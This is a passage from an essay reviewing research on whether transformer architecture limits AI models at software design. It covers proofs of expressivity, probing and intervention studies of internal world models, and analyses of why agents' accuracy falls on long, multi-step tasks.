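Agents do better. Qiao and colleagues define an agent as two transformers, one that decides whether to continue and one that carries out the next step, together with unlimited memory and a few simple tools for reading and writing it. They prove that for any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, some agent gives the same answers on every input on which the machine halts. Agents are therefore Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a program can, given enough time and memory. The transformers in the proof have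 constant depth and limited precision, and a single transformer can do both jobs if given a different prompt for each.

The proof works because each cycle of the agent performs one step of the machine, and one step needs only a small lookup. This takes very little intelligence, and a simple machine with unlimited paper is also Turing complete. So the result removes an obstacle but isn't evidence that agents are intelligent.

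Qiao and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 1,300 arithmetic expressions. In the agent version, the model picked the next operation and worked out its result, and a tool wrote that result back into the expression. On expressions with 30 operations, three models scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher this way than when they answered in one response. On short expressions, the agent version sometimes did worse, because every extra decision is another chance to make a mistake.

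### What training can find

These theorems are about whether suitable weights exist. An architecture can express a computation if some setting of the weights carries it out. A model can learn the computation if training finds such a setting, and a trained model runs it reliably if it gets the right answer nearly every time. Even if a transformer can express good design, it is possible that no training will teach it.

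Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied the second property in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They consider an idealised learner that sees correct chains up to a certain length and chooses the simplest transformer that fits them. They prove that, with a finite vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions, this transformer is guaranteed to be right on much longer chains only if the problem is already in TC⁰. For five cups, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the chain therefore loses its advantage when the test goes far enough beyond the training lengths, because the learner doesn't find the weights that would solve the problem, even though they exist.

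One obstacle is copying long, arbitrary strings. The other is finding an item by its position, or finding the most recent of several entries for the same item. For example, to apply swap number 617, a model has to find that swap in the input, and a counting method that worked up to 100 may not work at 617.

Kraus and colleagues also found a way round both obstacles. They give each memory cell its own label, called a signpost, and use it whenever the chain refers to that cell. They also record changes instead of values. If the log for x contains 3→7, 7→3 and 3→7, two changes lead to 7 and one leads away from it, so x is now 7. The current value can be found by counting the changes, without knowing their order. With this kind of log and an unlimited supply of labels, the same idealised learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at every length. Real vocabularies are finite, but one with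 128,000 tokens could provide many labels.

In experiments, transformers trained from scratch on ordinary chains of thought didn't generalize to longer problems, including rearrangement problems, and the new format helped. Using it in prompts also helped three existing language models. So a model's ability to solve longer problems depends partly on how it writes out its intermediate steps, which a developer can change while keeping the same architecture.

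In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much further by keeping the text short. They designed MicroPy, a small programming language that can express any computation, and trained a transformer with 10 layers and 59.5 million weights to execute it. Each step either looks something up or rewrites an expression by a fixed rule. There are finitely many kinds of step, so training could cover them all. When part of a calculation finishes, a separate program deletes the intermediate steps and leaves only the result.

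The training programs were random and ran for at most 128 lines. The test programs were written by people for tasks such as binary multiplication and solving logic puzzles, and ran for up to 7,552 lines. The model got every token right. This is consistent with the result of Kraus and colleagues, who assume that the chain keeps growing, because this model worked within a window of 4,096 tokens.

So training can produce a transformer that executes programs almost like an ordinary computer. But an ordinary computer can run a compiler perfectly and still cannot improve the compiler's design. The MicroPy model received complete programs and never had to write one.

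### A horizon for reliable reasoning

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue for a limit on the third property. They gave twelve models puzzles that require finding a sequence of exact moves, and report that accuracy without tools falls below 50% when the shortest solution has somewhere between 19 and 31 moves. They attribute this to attention and describe an "architectural ceiling".

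Their explanation is that the chance of an error rises with each step, because the model's attention spreads over an ever longer text. If the error rate at step d is ε₀ + sd, the chance of getting m steps right is at most

exp(−mε₀ − sm(m + 1)/2).

Guo and colleagues use values for GPT-4o that come to about ε₀ = 0.02 and s = 0.001. With these values, the formula gives 78% at 10 steps, 50% at 22 and 34% at 30, very close to what they measured.

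The result is less impressive as a theorem, because the conclusion follows from the assumed error rate, and Guo and colleagues chose the values to fit the same accuracy curve. Under further assumptions, they also proved a limit on how much information one layer of attention can read, but it is far too high to explain the failures. The limit is about 18,000 bits for GPT-4o, while a puzzle with 16 objects needs 44. They acknowledge this and describe a rigorous link between the limit and the rising error rate as an open problem.

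Training a model on solutions of the best length improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. This is some evidence against an easy fix through training, but other training methods might still work. The MicroPy model completed 7,552 lines, which is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling, since an error rate of even 2% per line would make its chance of doing so about 10⁻⁶⁶. Its job was easier, though, because it followed rules instead of searching for a solution, and its old working kept disappearing from the context. That fits the idea that long, self-written contexts cause errors, but it also suggests that managing the context may prevent them. This formula can't establish how reliable current models are over many steps, which has to be measured.

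### Do any of these theorems apply to design?

None of these theorems directly addresses software design or mathematical theory-building. They all concern tasks with a definite right answer, such as finding the final order of shuffled cups. Guo and colleagues state that their account yields no prediction for open-ended generation, where many outputs are acceptable. Software design and the choice of mathematical definitions are largely open-ended in this sense.

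One could try to formalize concept formation, for example as the problem of finding the definition that most shortens the proofs of a thousand given theorems. This problem has at least one best answer, but finding it might well be infeasible for any computer. In that case, a theorem about the problem's difficulty wouldn't show a limit specific to transformers.

The positive results are more informative, because they imply that no limit specific to transformers makes good software design impossible in principle. If a computer could design software well in a feasible number of steps, a transformer with a long enough chain of thought, or an agent with a memory, could express the same procedure. If no computer could, perhaps because Naur was right that rules can't capture a theory, a different neural network running on the same computers wouldn't help. A transformer might still be unable to design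 software well in a single pass, but no coding agent designs a system that way.

This is possible only in a weak sense, because the chain might be impractically long and training might never find the right weights. Kraus and colleagues come closest to identifying a difficulty that matters for design, since an agent maintaining a large program has to know which of many recorded decisions still applies. But version control already records each change as an old line and a new one, which is close to the format they recommend.

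Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, makes a broader claim. Zhang begins with models that explain perfectly how to compare two decimals and then say that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. This gap between explaining and doing, Zhang argues, comes from the architecture together with the way companies train it, and more data or scale won't remove it. There are three parts to the argument:

- a token's vector mixes the meanings that it has in many contexts, so "9.11" never settles into being a number;
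- the feedforward layers can only approximate exact operations, not carry them out;
- learning to predict the next token doesn't connect the description of a procedure with its execution.

The second part is too strong as an impossibility claim. Zhang's analysis concentrates on feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which output x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network can't multiply every pair of real numbers exactly. But language models work on digits, and for whole numbers x, ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is 1 when x is at least 0 and 0 when x is negative, which makes it a threshold gate. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* uses the ease of building such gates to show that these networks are at least as powerful as threshold circuits. They can easily compare two decimals of limited length.

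The MicroPy model is a counterexample to the third part, at least if that part is also meant as an impossibility claim. It learned by predicting tokens, and it executes procedures defined in its context. Zhang could reply that its training data contained nothing else, and that such neat mechanisms break down when a model learns from the whole internet. This is a reasonable hypothesis about present training, but no theorem supports it. Zhang also excludes tools and explicit reasoning steps from the analysis. Zhang cites a proof that intermediate steps make transformers more powerful, but regards such steps as workarounds rather than a cure. That distinction matters little to someone who has to maintain the resulting program, if the workaround succeeds.

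The gap that Zhang describes is still worth looking for in software design, because a model might state good design principles while writing patches that violate them. One could test for this by asking a model which existing part of a program a new feature should use, then checking whether its own patch uses that part.

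## Whether models hold internal models of what they read

A language model's cache holds no information beyond what is in the text and the weights, so people who say that the model has "only text" are right in that respect. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, treats a language model as a fixed function from the tokens in its window to the probabilities of the next token, so two runs with the same tokens in the window give the same probabilities, whatever happened earlier. Højer concludes that models perform statistical inference and do not reason. But a proof checker is also a fixed function of its input, so this description leaves open how a model computes its probabilities.

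Later tokens can build on results already in the cache, so it is wrong to say that a model has only text to work with when it computes. The cached results add no information to the text, but they save the model from repeating work, much as mathematicians can use a theorem without deriving it from the axioms each time.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, observed this in a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gives a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. To locate the taxi after 30 moves, the network mostly uses the positions it computed at several recent moves, rather than adding up all 30 moves from the start. Erasing those stored positions made the taxi's current position harder to read from the network, but erasing the moves themselves did not.

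### How probing and intervention work

To find out what a network represents, researchers usually start with a probe, a simple formula that predicts a fact from the network's vectors. Suppose the fact is whether a certain square on a game board is empty. The researchers run the network on thousands of games, save the vector h that one layer produces after each move, and record whether the square was empty. They then choose a vector w and a number b so that w·h + b is positive when the square is empty and negative when it isn't, and test the formula on other games.

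A high probe score can be misleading because a complicated probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes fitted to scrambled labels or to an untrained network. Even if the network does contain a fact, it might not use it.

To check whether the network uses the fact, researchers change h partway through a run, for example by subtracting the direction that stands for "empty" and adding the one for "occupied", and let the remaining layers continue. If the network relies on these directions, its next move should suit the altered board and not the real one.

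### Othello

This approach became well known through Othello, a game in which each move places a disc and turns over lines of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves with legal ones. The training data contained no boards or rules. One move can turn over many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square, but the researchers could use probes to recover the whole board from the network's vectors. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how they also edited the vectors to represent a different board, and the predicted moves changed accordingly.

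At first, only fairly complicated probes worked well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) showed that this was because earlier probes had looked for black and white discs, while the network records whether a square belongs to the current player, the opponent or nobody. With those labels, simple probes worked, and adding or subtracting vectors was enough to control the network's moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout.

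So a transformer can form an internal model of something that its text never describes directly. But this evidence comes from Othello, which, unlike software, has 64 squares and fixed rules.

### Programs and rhymes

In 2024 Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a transformer on short programs that act in a grid world. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports that probes on that network recovered both the current state of a running program and states the program had not yet reached.

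Silva and colleagues then studied agents working on real codebases. They recorded 22,714 runs by two open-weight models on 1,231 tasks, with a median of 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens per run. After each edit, they checked whether the code parsed, whether it passed the tests, whether fewer tests failed than at the start, and whether the agent had broken a test that used to pass. They trained probes to read these four facts from the models' vectors.

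Each probe's score is its AUC, which for the tests is the chance that it rates a random passing version above a random failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. In predicting whether the code passed its tests, the best probe scored 0.83 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 on Laguna-XS.2, while probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed at 0.5. Probes fitted on one set of tasks also worked on the other, with somewhat lower scores.

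Silva and colleagues also report that the vectors predict the results of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. On one benchmark, the AUC for predicting whether the code passes the tests fell from about 0.77 for the current code to 0.55 for the code 25 steps later, and on the other it fell from 0.82 to 0.65. These results are weaker evidence of planning than they appear. Half of the runs had at most two edits, so the code 25 steps later may often be the code the agent already has. The vectors might also reflect how hard the task is, which would help predict success even if the agent had no plan.

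The study had no interventions, so it doesn't show that the agents act on this information. The four facts are also far less than a theory in Naur's sense. A programmer who knows that the tests pass may not know why the program is structured as it is.

There is better evidence of planning for a much smaller task. In 2025, Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". The researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, although they had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

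They confirmed by intervention that the model was using it. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the representation of the rhyme. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. It often changed the rest of the line to fit the new ending. So a general-purpose language model can choose a goal internally and write towards it, at least over a line of verse.

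### A map of Manhattan

The best-known contrary evidence comes from an earlier study of the taxi routes, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper first identifies a flaw in the usual test, which counts how often a model's next move is legal. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

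Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at whole continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection and share a destination, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks. Nearly all of each model's next turns were legal, and the model trained on true shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

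The table shows how the three models did on harder tests. For the detours, each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the model rated lowest. The last column comes from Beckmann and colleagues, who counted the intersections they could identify from the network's vectors at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Same-continuation score (1 is perfect) | Valid routes with detours | Intersections identified reliably |
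|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 6% | 12.7% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 4% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a check, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the real street map.

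Beckmann and colleagues examined the vectors of the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. For each intersection, they averaged the vectors from many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction for that intersection. They then edited the model's vectors, subtracting the direction for the taxi's true position and adding the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. Probes also recovered the streets, identifying the correct next intersection 89% of the time when given an intersection and a legal move.

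The errors arose because the model lost track of its position. It represents about 4,500 intersections in vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the directions for different intersections overlap. Normally, the signal for the true position is much stronger than the others. But training hardly ever included rides that were still far from their destination after many turns. Late in such a ride, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. The model then makes a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at its true position.

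When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a test with frequent detours, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, but most failures remained.

This weakens Wentworth's inference that a model whose output is inconsistent has no unified picture behind it. The random-walk model's routes implied an impossible city even though the model had a nearly complete map.

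Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion holds for the other two models, whose internal maps were poor. The one trained on altered shortest paths had the same design as the random-walk model, so architecture can't explain the difference. The random-walk data was nearly three times as large, but its variety probably also mattered, because efficient routes leave out much of the city. Vafa and colleagues found something similar with two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on synthetic games kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately.

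They also tested general-purpose chat models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be true, scoring only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now very old. Also, a test of behaviour can't show whether it lacked a model of the seats or had one and misused it, as the taxi model did.

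### Orbits without gravity

Predicting the next item in a sequence may not require the theory a scientist would want. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had already learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples to predict this force.

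Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. The formula for one sample was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search then recovered Newton's law every time.

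Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the earlier team had presented the data. That team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that the networks learned to cope with small errors.

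They found that the context length determined which theory emerged. With 100 past positions, the vectors encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, as in Kepler's description of orbits, but encoded the force less accurately. With only two past positions, the vectors encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately. The longer context also gave better predictions.

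This result partly supports the view that architecture is to blame, because a design choice changed what the network learned. A network given a planet's whole history has little need for a law of force. But the ellipse is also a correct model of these orbits, and the same kind of network learned either description. Liu and colleagues think the force description would generalize better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. They also probed the network's internal activations without changing them, so it is unclear whether the short-context network uses the force description to make its predictions.

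The 2025 study also includes a small test of general language models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without saying that these 10 numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor. The models had surely encountered Newton's law in training, so they must have failed to recognise that it applied. Naur used Newton's mechanics to make the same distinction between knowing a law and seeing where it applies. All three models are from 2025, and far stronger ones exist now.

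The same study compares architectures. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on sequences of steps along a line with five positions. They then taught the networks arbitrary labels that depended only on the position, and checked whether different sequences ending in the same position got the same label. The transformer scored 0.48 out of 1. Four recurrent designs, which update a fixed-size state, did better, scoring between 0.57 and 0.78. None of the architectures did well on Othello. The transformer scored highest on the equivalent test with Othello boards, at 0.70, but it was worse than three of the four recurrent designs at telling different boards apart.

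All five designs tended to treat two states as alike if they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the board, the boards often had errors that left the legal moves unchanged. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar vectors. They argue that this is useful because the model can confuse two such intersections and still make a legal turn. It would be less useful in software design, where a good structure and a bad one can pass the same tests.

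### Fractured representations

A network that always gives the right answer might still have a poor representation of the subject. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues this using two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by the standard method, adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce the error until its picture looked identical.

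Each network takes only a position in the picture as input, so the activity of each neuron can be displayed as an image. In the bred network, the left–right symmetry of the skull appears in an early layer, and later layers build on it. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only in the final output, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

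Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network stores one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They compare it to badly organised code full of copied logic. If large language models have the same problem, they may do well on familiar tasks but struggle to extend an idea or learn something new, which would make the problem a plausible cause of their weakness at theory-building.

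The evidence about language models is thin. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. This suggests that GPT-3 added differently depending on the objects. Kumar and colleagues expect such visible signs to fade in larger models while the underlying disorder may remain, so only studies of the models' internals could settle whether it does.

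Some of those studies suggest the opposite. Anthropic found evidence that Claude represents many meanings in a form shared across languages. Anthropic also found that a component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active in plain arithmetic, in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where it helped predict the year. A fractured network would lack this kind of reuse. But these are only a few examples from one model, so other concepts could still be fractured.

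The skull is also a poor guide to language models because the trained network only had to reproduce a single picture, and storing the symmetry only once would not have helped it do so. A language model has to predict far more text than it can memorize, so it benefits from reusing what it learns. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference between the trained and bred networks to training for a single fixed objective, not to architecture. They gave the trained network the same design as the bred one.

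### What a persistent mental model would also have to do

Most of these networks are small and were trained on only one game, city or kind of orbit. Their successes show what a transformer can represent, and their failures show that good predictions don't guarantee a good internal model. These results don't show how often a frontier model forms a sound internal model of a large program, or whether it could maintain one through months of work.

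A representation has to stay consistent to count as a persistent mental model. The taxi model's representation stayed consistent for most rides and often recovered after a brief mix-up between two intersections, but it became less reliable on long, unfamiliar routes. A program also has many more interdependent parts than a taxi has possible positions.

An internal model also has to change when it turns out to be wrong. The taxi model updates the taxi's position with every move, but its street map is in the weights. If the city closed a street, the model would probably continue to send taxis down it. A language model's weights contain no map of a company's private codebase, so it has to build one from its context. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can form new representations in context and still fail to use them when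 needed.

The cache also makes revision awkward, because a standard transformer never changes old entries. If a model encodes a wrong account of a module at step 10 and a corrected one at step 200, both remain in the cache, and attention has to give more weight to the later one. Researchers could study this by putting a plausible but false claim about a module in an agent's context, then later showing the agent a failed test that contradicts the claim. Probes would show which version the vectors encode afterwards, and interventions would show which one guides the agent's edits.

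Finally, the representation has to carry over to a new session. A complete transcript would be enough to rebuild the cache and whatever internal model the agent had, so the loss in practice depends on which text the agent discards. Researchers could measure that loss by probing the agent's vectors just before and just after a compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, to see which facts about the program the summary did not preserve.

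## Why performance falls on long tasks

An agent can be almost perfect at each step of a long task and still fail most of the time. Suppose that it gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, and the length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. This probability falls to 50% after about 69 steps when p = 99%, and after about 693 when p = 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks understate progress. A short test would barely separate these two models, but on a task of 500 steps, the first succeeds 0.7% of the time and the second 61%.

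The two models could have exactly the same design, so someone who had tried only the first would be wrong to conclude that no model of that design could complete 500 steps.

The assumption of independence fails on real tasks in several ways. Agents can repair their mistakes. If tests catch nine in ten mistakes and the agent fixes them, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the agent can work ten times as long without any change to the network. But one mistake can also make the next more likely.

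Some tasks are also harder than others of the same length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, normally runs an agent six times on each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of them. So most of these failures came from something about the particular tasks, not from random slips.

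### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

Five of the seven models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first turn, but every model got less accurate as the run went on. When the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run by turn 15. If a model's accuracy had stayed at 99%, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones that were equally accurate on the first turn.

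This decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a made-up history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after a flawless history, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Greater model size helped only with the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

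If the architecture caused self-conditioning, every transformer that can attend to its own earlier answers should show it. The training explanation is that learning to predict text teaches a model to continue patterns, including lists of wrong sums. The data clearly favour the training explanation, because Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for this, neither of which involves a new kind of network. The reinforcement learning may have steered the models towards the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may weaken the influence of those turns.

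Other remedies were less reliable. When prompted to recheck the total, some models used up their context window and others made new mistakes. Taking a majority vote among many answers barely helped.

The running sum is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example when an agent kept rewording a search that had already failed. They admit these judgements are subjective.

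They also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be about 99.99% and Claude's about 99.95%, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would explain a fivefold difference in length. These models are several generations old, and the more recent measurements come from harder kinds of work.

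The failure to get past six numbers came from training, not from the depth limit on a single pass through a transformer. A circuit of fixed depth can add a long list of numbers, so some setting of the weights could do this in one pass, but training had not produced one.

The hybrid model Qwen3-Next beat larger models that use only standard attention. Sinha and colleagues treat this as a hint that architecture matters, but the models also differed in their training, so the result can't show that architecture made the difference. They describe their findings in general as observations about current models, not inherent properties of transformers.

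### Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim of a ceiling on long reasoning came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, each in increasing sizes. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although their length limit allowed more. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

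A small, constant error rate can produce a sudden collapse like this, even without a ceiling on ability. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.003% with ten. Sinha and colleagues add that the models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong, which suggests that they failed at execution rather than reasoning.

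Critics also found faults in the test. Alex Lawsen replied that the largest puzzles required more text than the models could produce. A puzzle with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, so at five tokens per move the answer would need over 160,000 tokens, while the limit was 64,000. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, models wrote correct ones. He also noticed that the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain rules, have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple had counted the models' answers to these as failures. In another reply, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan called the collapse an "agentic gap" because the models had no tools.

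Tools make a large difference on similar puzzles. On the rearrangement puzzles used by Guo and colleagues, the models solved 17% to 42% by written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with tools.

The replies don't explain all of Apple's results. The ten-disk tower takes only 1,023 moves, which fit easily within the limit, and models failed on small river crossings that do have solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disk tower but failed a crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. If architecture limited the number of steps, the 11-move puzzle should have been easier. A better explanation of this result is the Apple researchers' suggestion that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few of them in training.

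### Longer contexts

There is a good architectural reason to expect trouble with long contexts. Attention gives each token a share of a fixed total, so more tokens mean more competition. Suppose that one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of N irrelevant ones. Its share of the attention is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N),

which is 96% when N is 1,000 but only 18% when N is 100,000. The same formula shows why this isn't a fixed ceiling. A lead of 14.6 points would restore the 96%, because the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the length, and training can teach a model to score relevant tokens higher.

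In practice, performance falls as contexts grow. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which accuracy depended on where the relevant passage appeared and fell when researchers added irrelevant sentences. One of these studies, by Du and colleagues (2025), found that longer contexts reduced performance even when the extra text was blank space or the researchers masked it.

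If masking keeps the extra tokens from competing for attention, dilution can't be the whole explanation. The remaining difference is that the relevant text is further from the question. Distance might hurt performance because of a weakness in how transformers mark positions, which would be architectural, or because too few training examples depend on distant passages.

Guo and colleagues tried to measure dilution directly. They found that attention spread out by 0.023 bits per reasoning step, which would account for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to fading attention on the few tokens that record the puzzle's state, but they didn't measure this separately.

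Performance also depends on what the model has to keep track of. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a model kept a counter by writing down the new value at every step and reading it back. The counter stayed correct over runs where the running sum failed, probably because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding two digits. The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Pai and Xian with 196 dependent tool calls, in which the model never wrote down the round number and lost track of it.

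*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests more recent models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (running in Claude Code) both scored about four-fifths lower at 13 steps than on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. The weights were the same, so the surrounding tools must have made the difference. But a longer chain of events is also a harder engineering problem, so we can't attribute the whole decline to context length.

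Architecture probably contributes more to this kind of failure than to self-conditioning. But the size of the drop in performance varies with training, model size and tools, which suggests that engineers can reduce it.

### Mistakes that the agent builds on

Agents on long tasks do not seem to fail mostly by forgetting, as we would expect if a lack of memory were the main obstacle. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on data analysis in which each request builds on earlier results. It distinguishes three kinds of error: failing to recall earlier information, using the wrong version of the data, and "cascade" errors, where the current step is correct but starts from a wrong earlier result. Together these made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. Cascade errors were the most common of the three.

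*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes an agent that leaves a filter out of a database query, saves the resulting table, and later treats the table as correct. Its later work can be consistent and still wrong. As the work grows, agents tend to patch the latest symptom instead of rechecking their assumptions, much like the programmers who ruined Naur's compiler.

The problem seems to be that agents don't check enough, rather than a limit of the architecture. A standard transformer never revises old entries in its cache, but the wrong table is usually in a file, and the agent could rebuild it at any time. A person who inherited the table without checking it would make the same mistake. Training can improve checking, as the experiment that rewarded agents for good checks showed.

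Mistakes also make runs longer, so a link between long runs and failure doesn't prove that length causes failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, because repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation run. Its main example is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two actions changed anything outside the agent, and one of them sent a message to the wrong person.

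### Choices that depend on later work

Some errors are closer to software design. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) studies forks, which are points in a long task where an agent has to choose how to proceed. On average, models chose worse when the right choice depended on work further in the future.

Raising the reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest did little to improve accuracy, which fell by 0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose by 2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models already wrote the most reasoning at the forks where they were least accurate.

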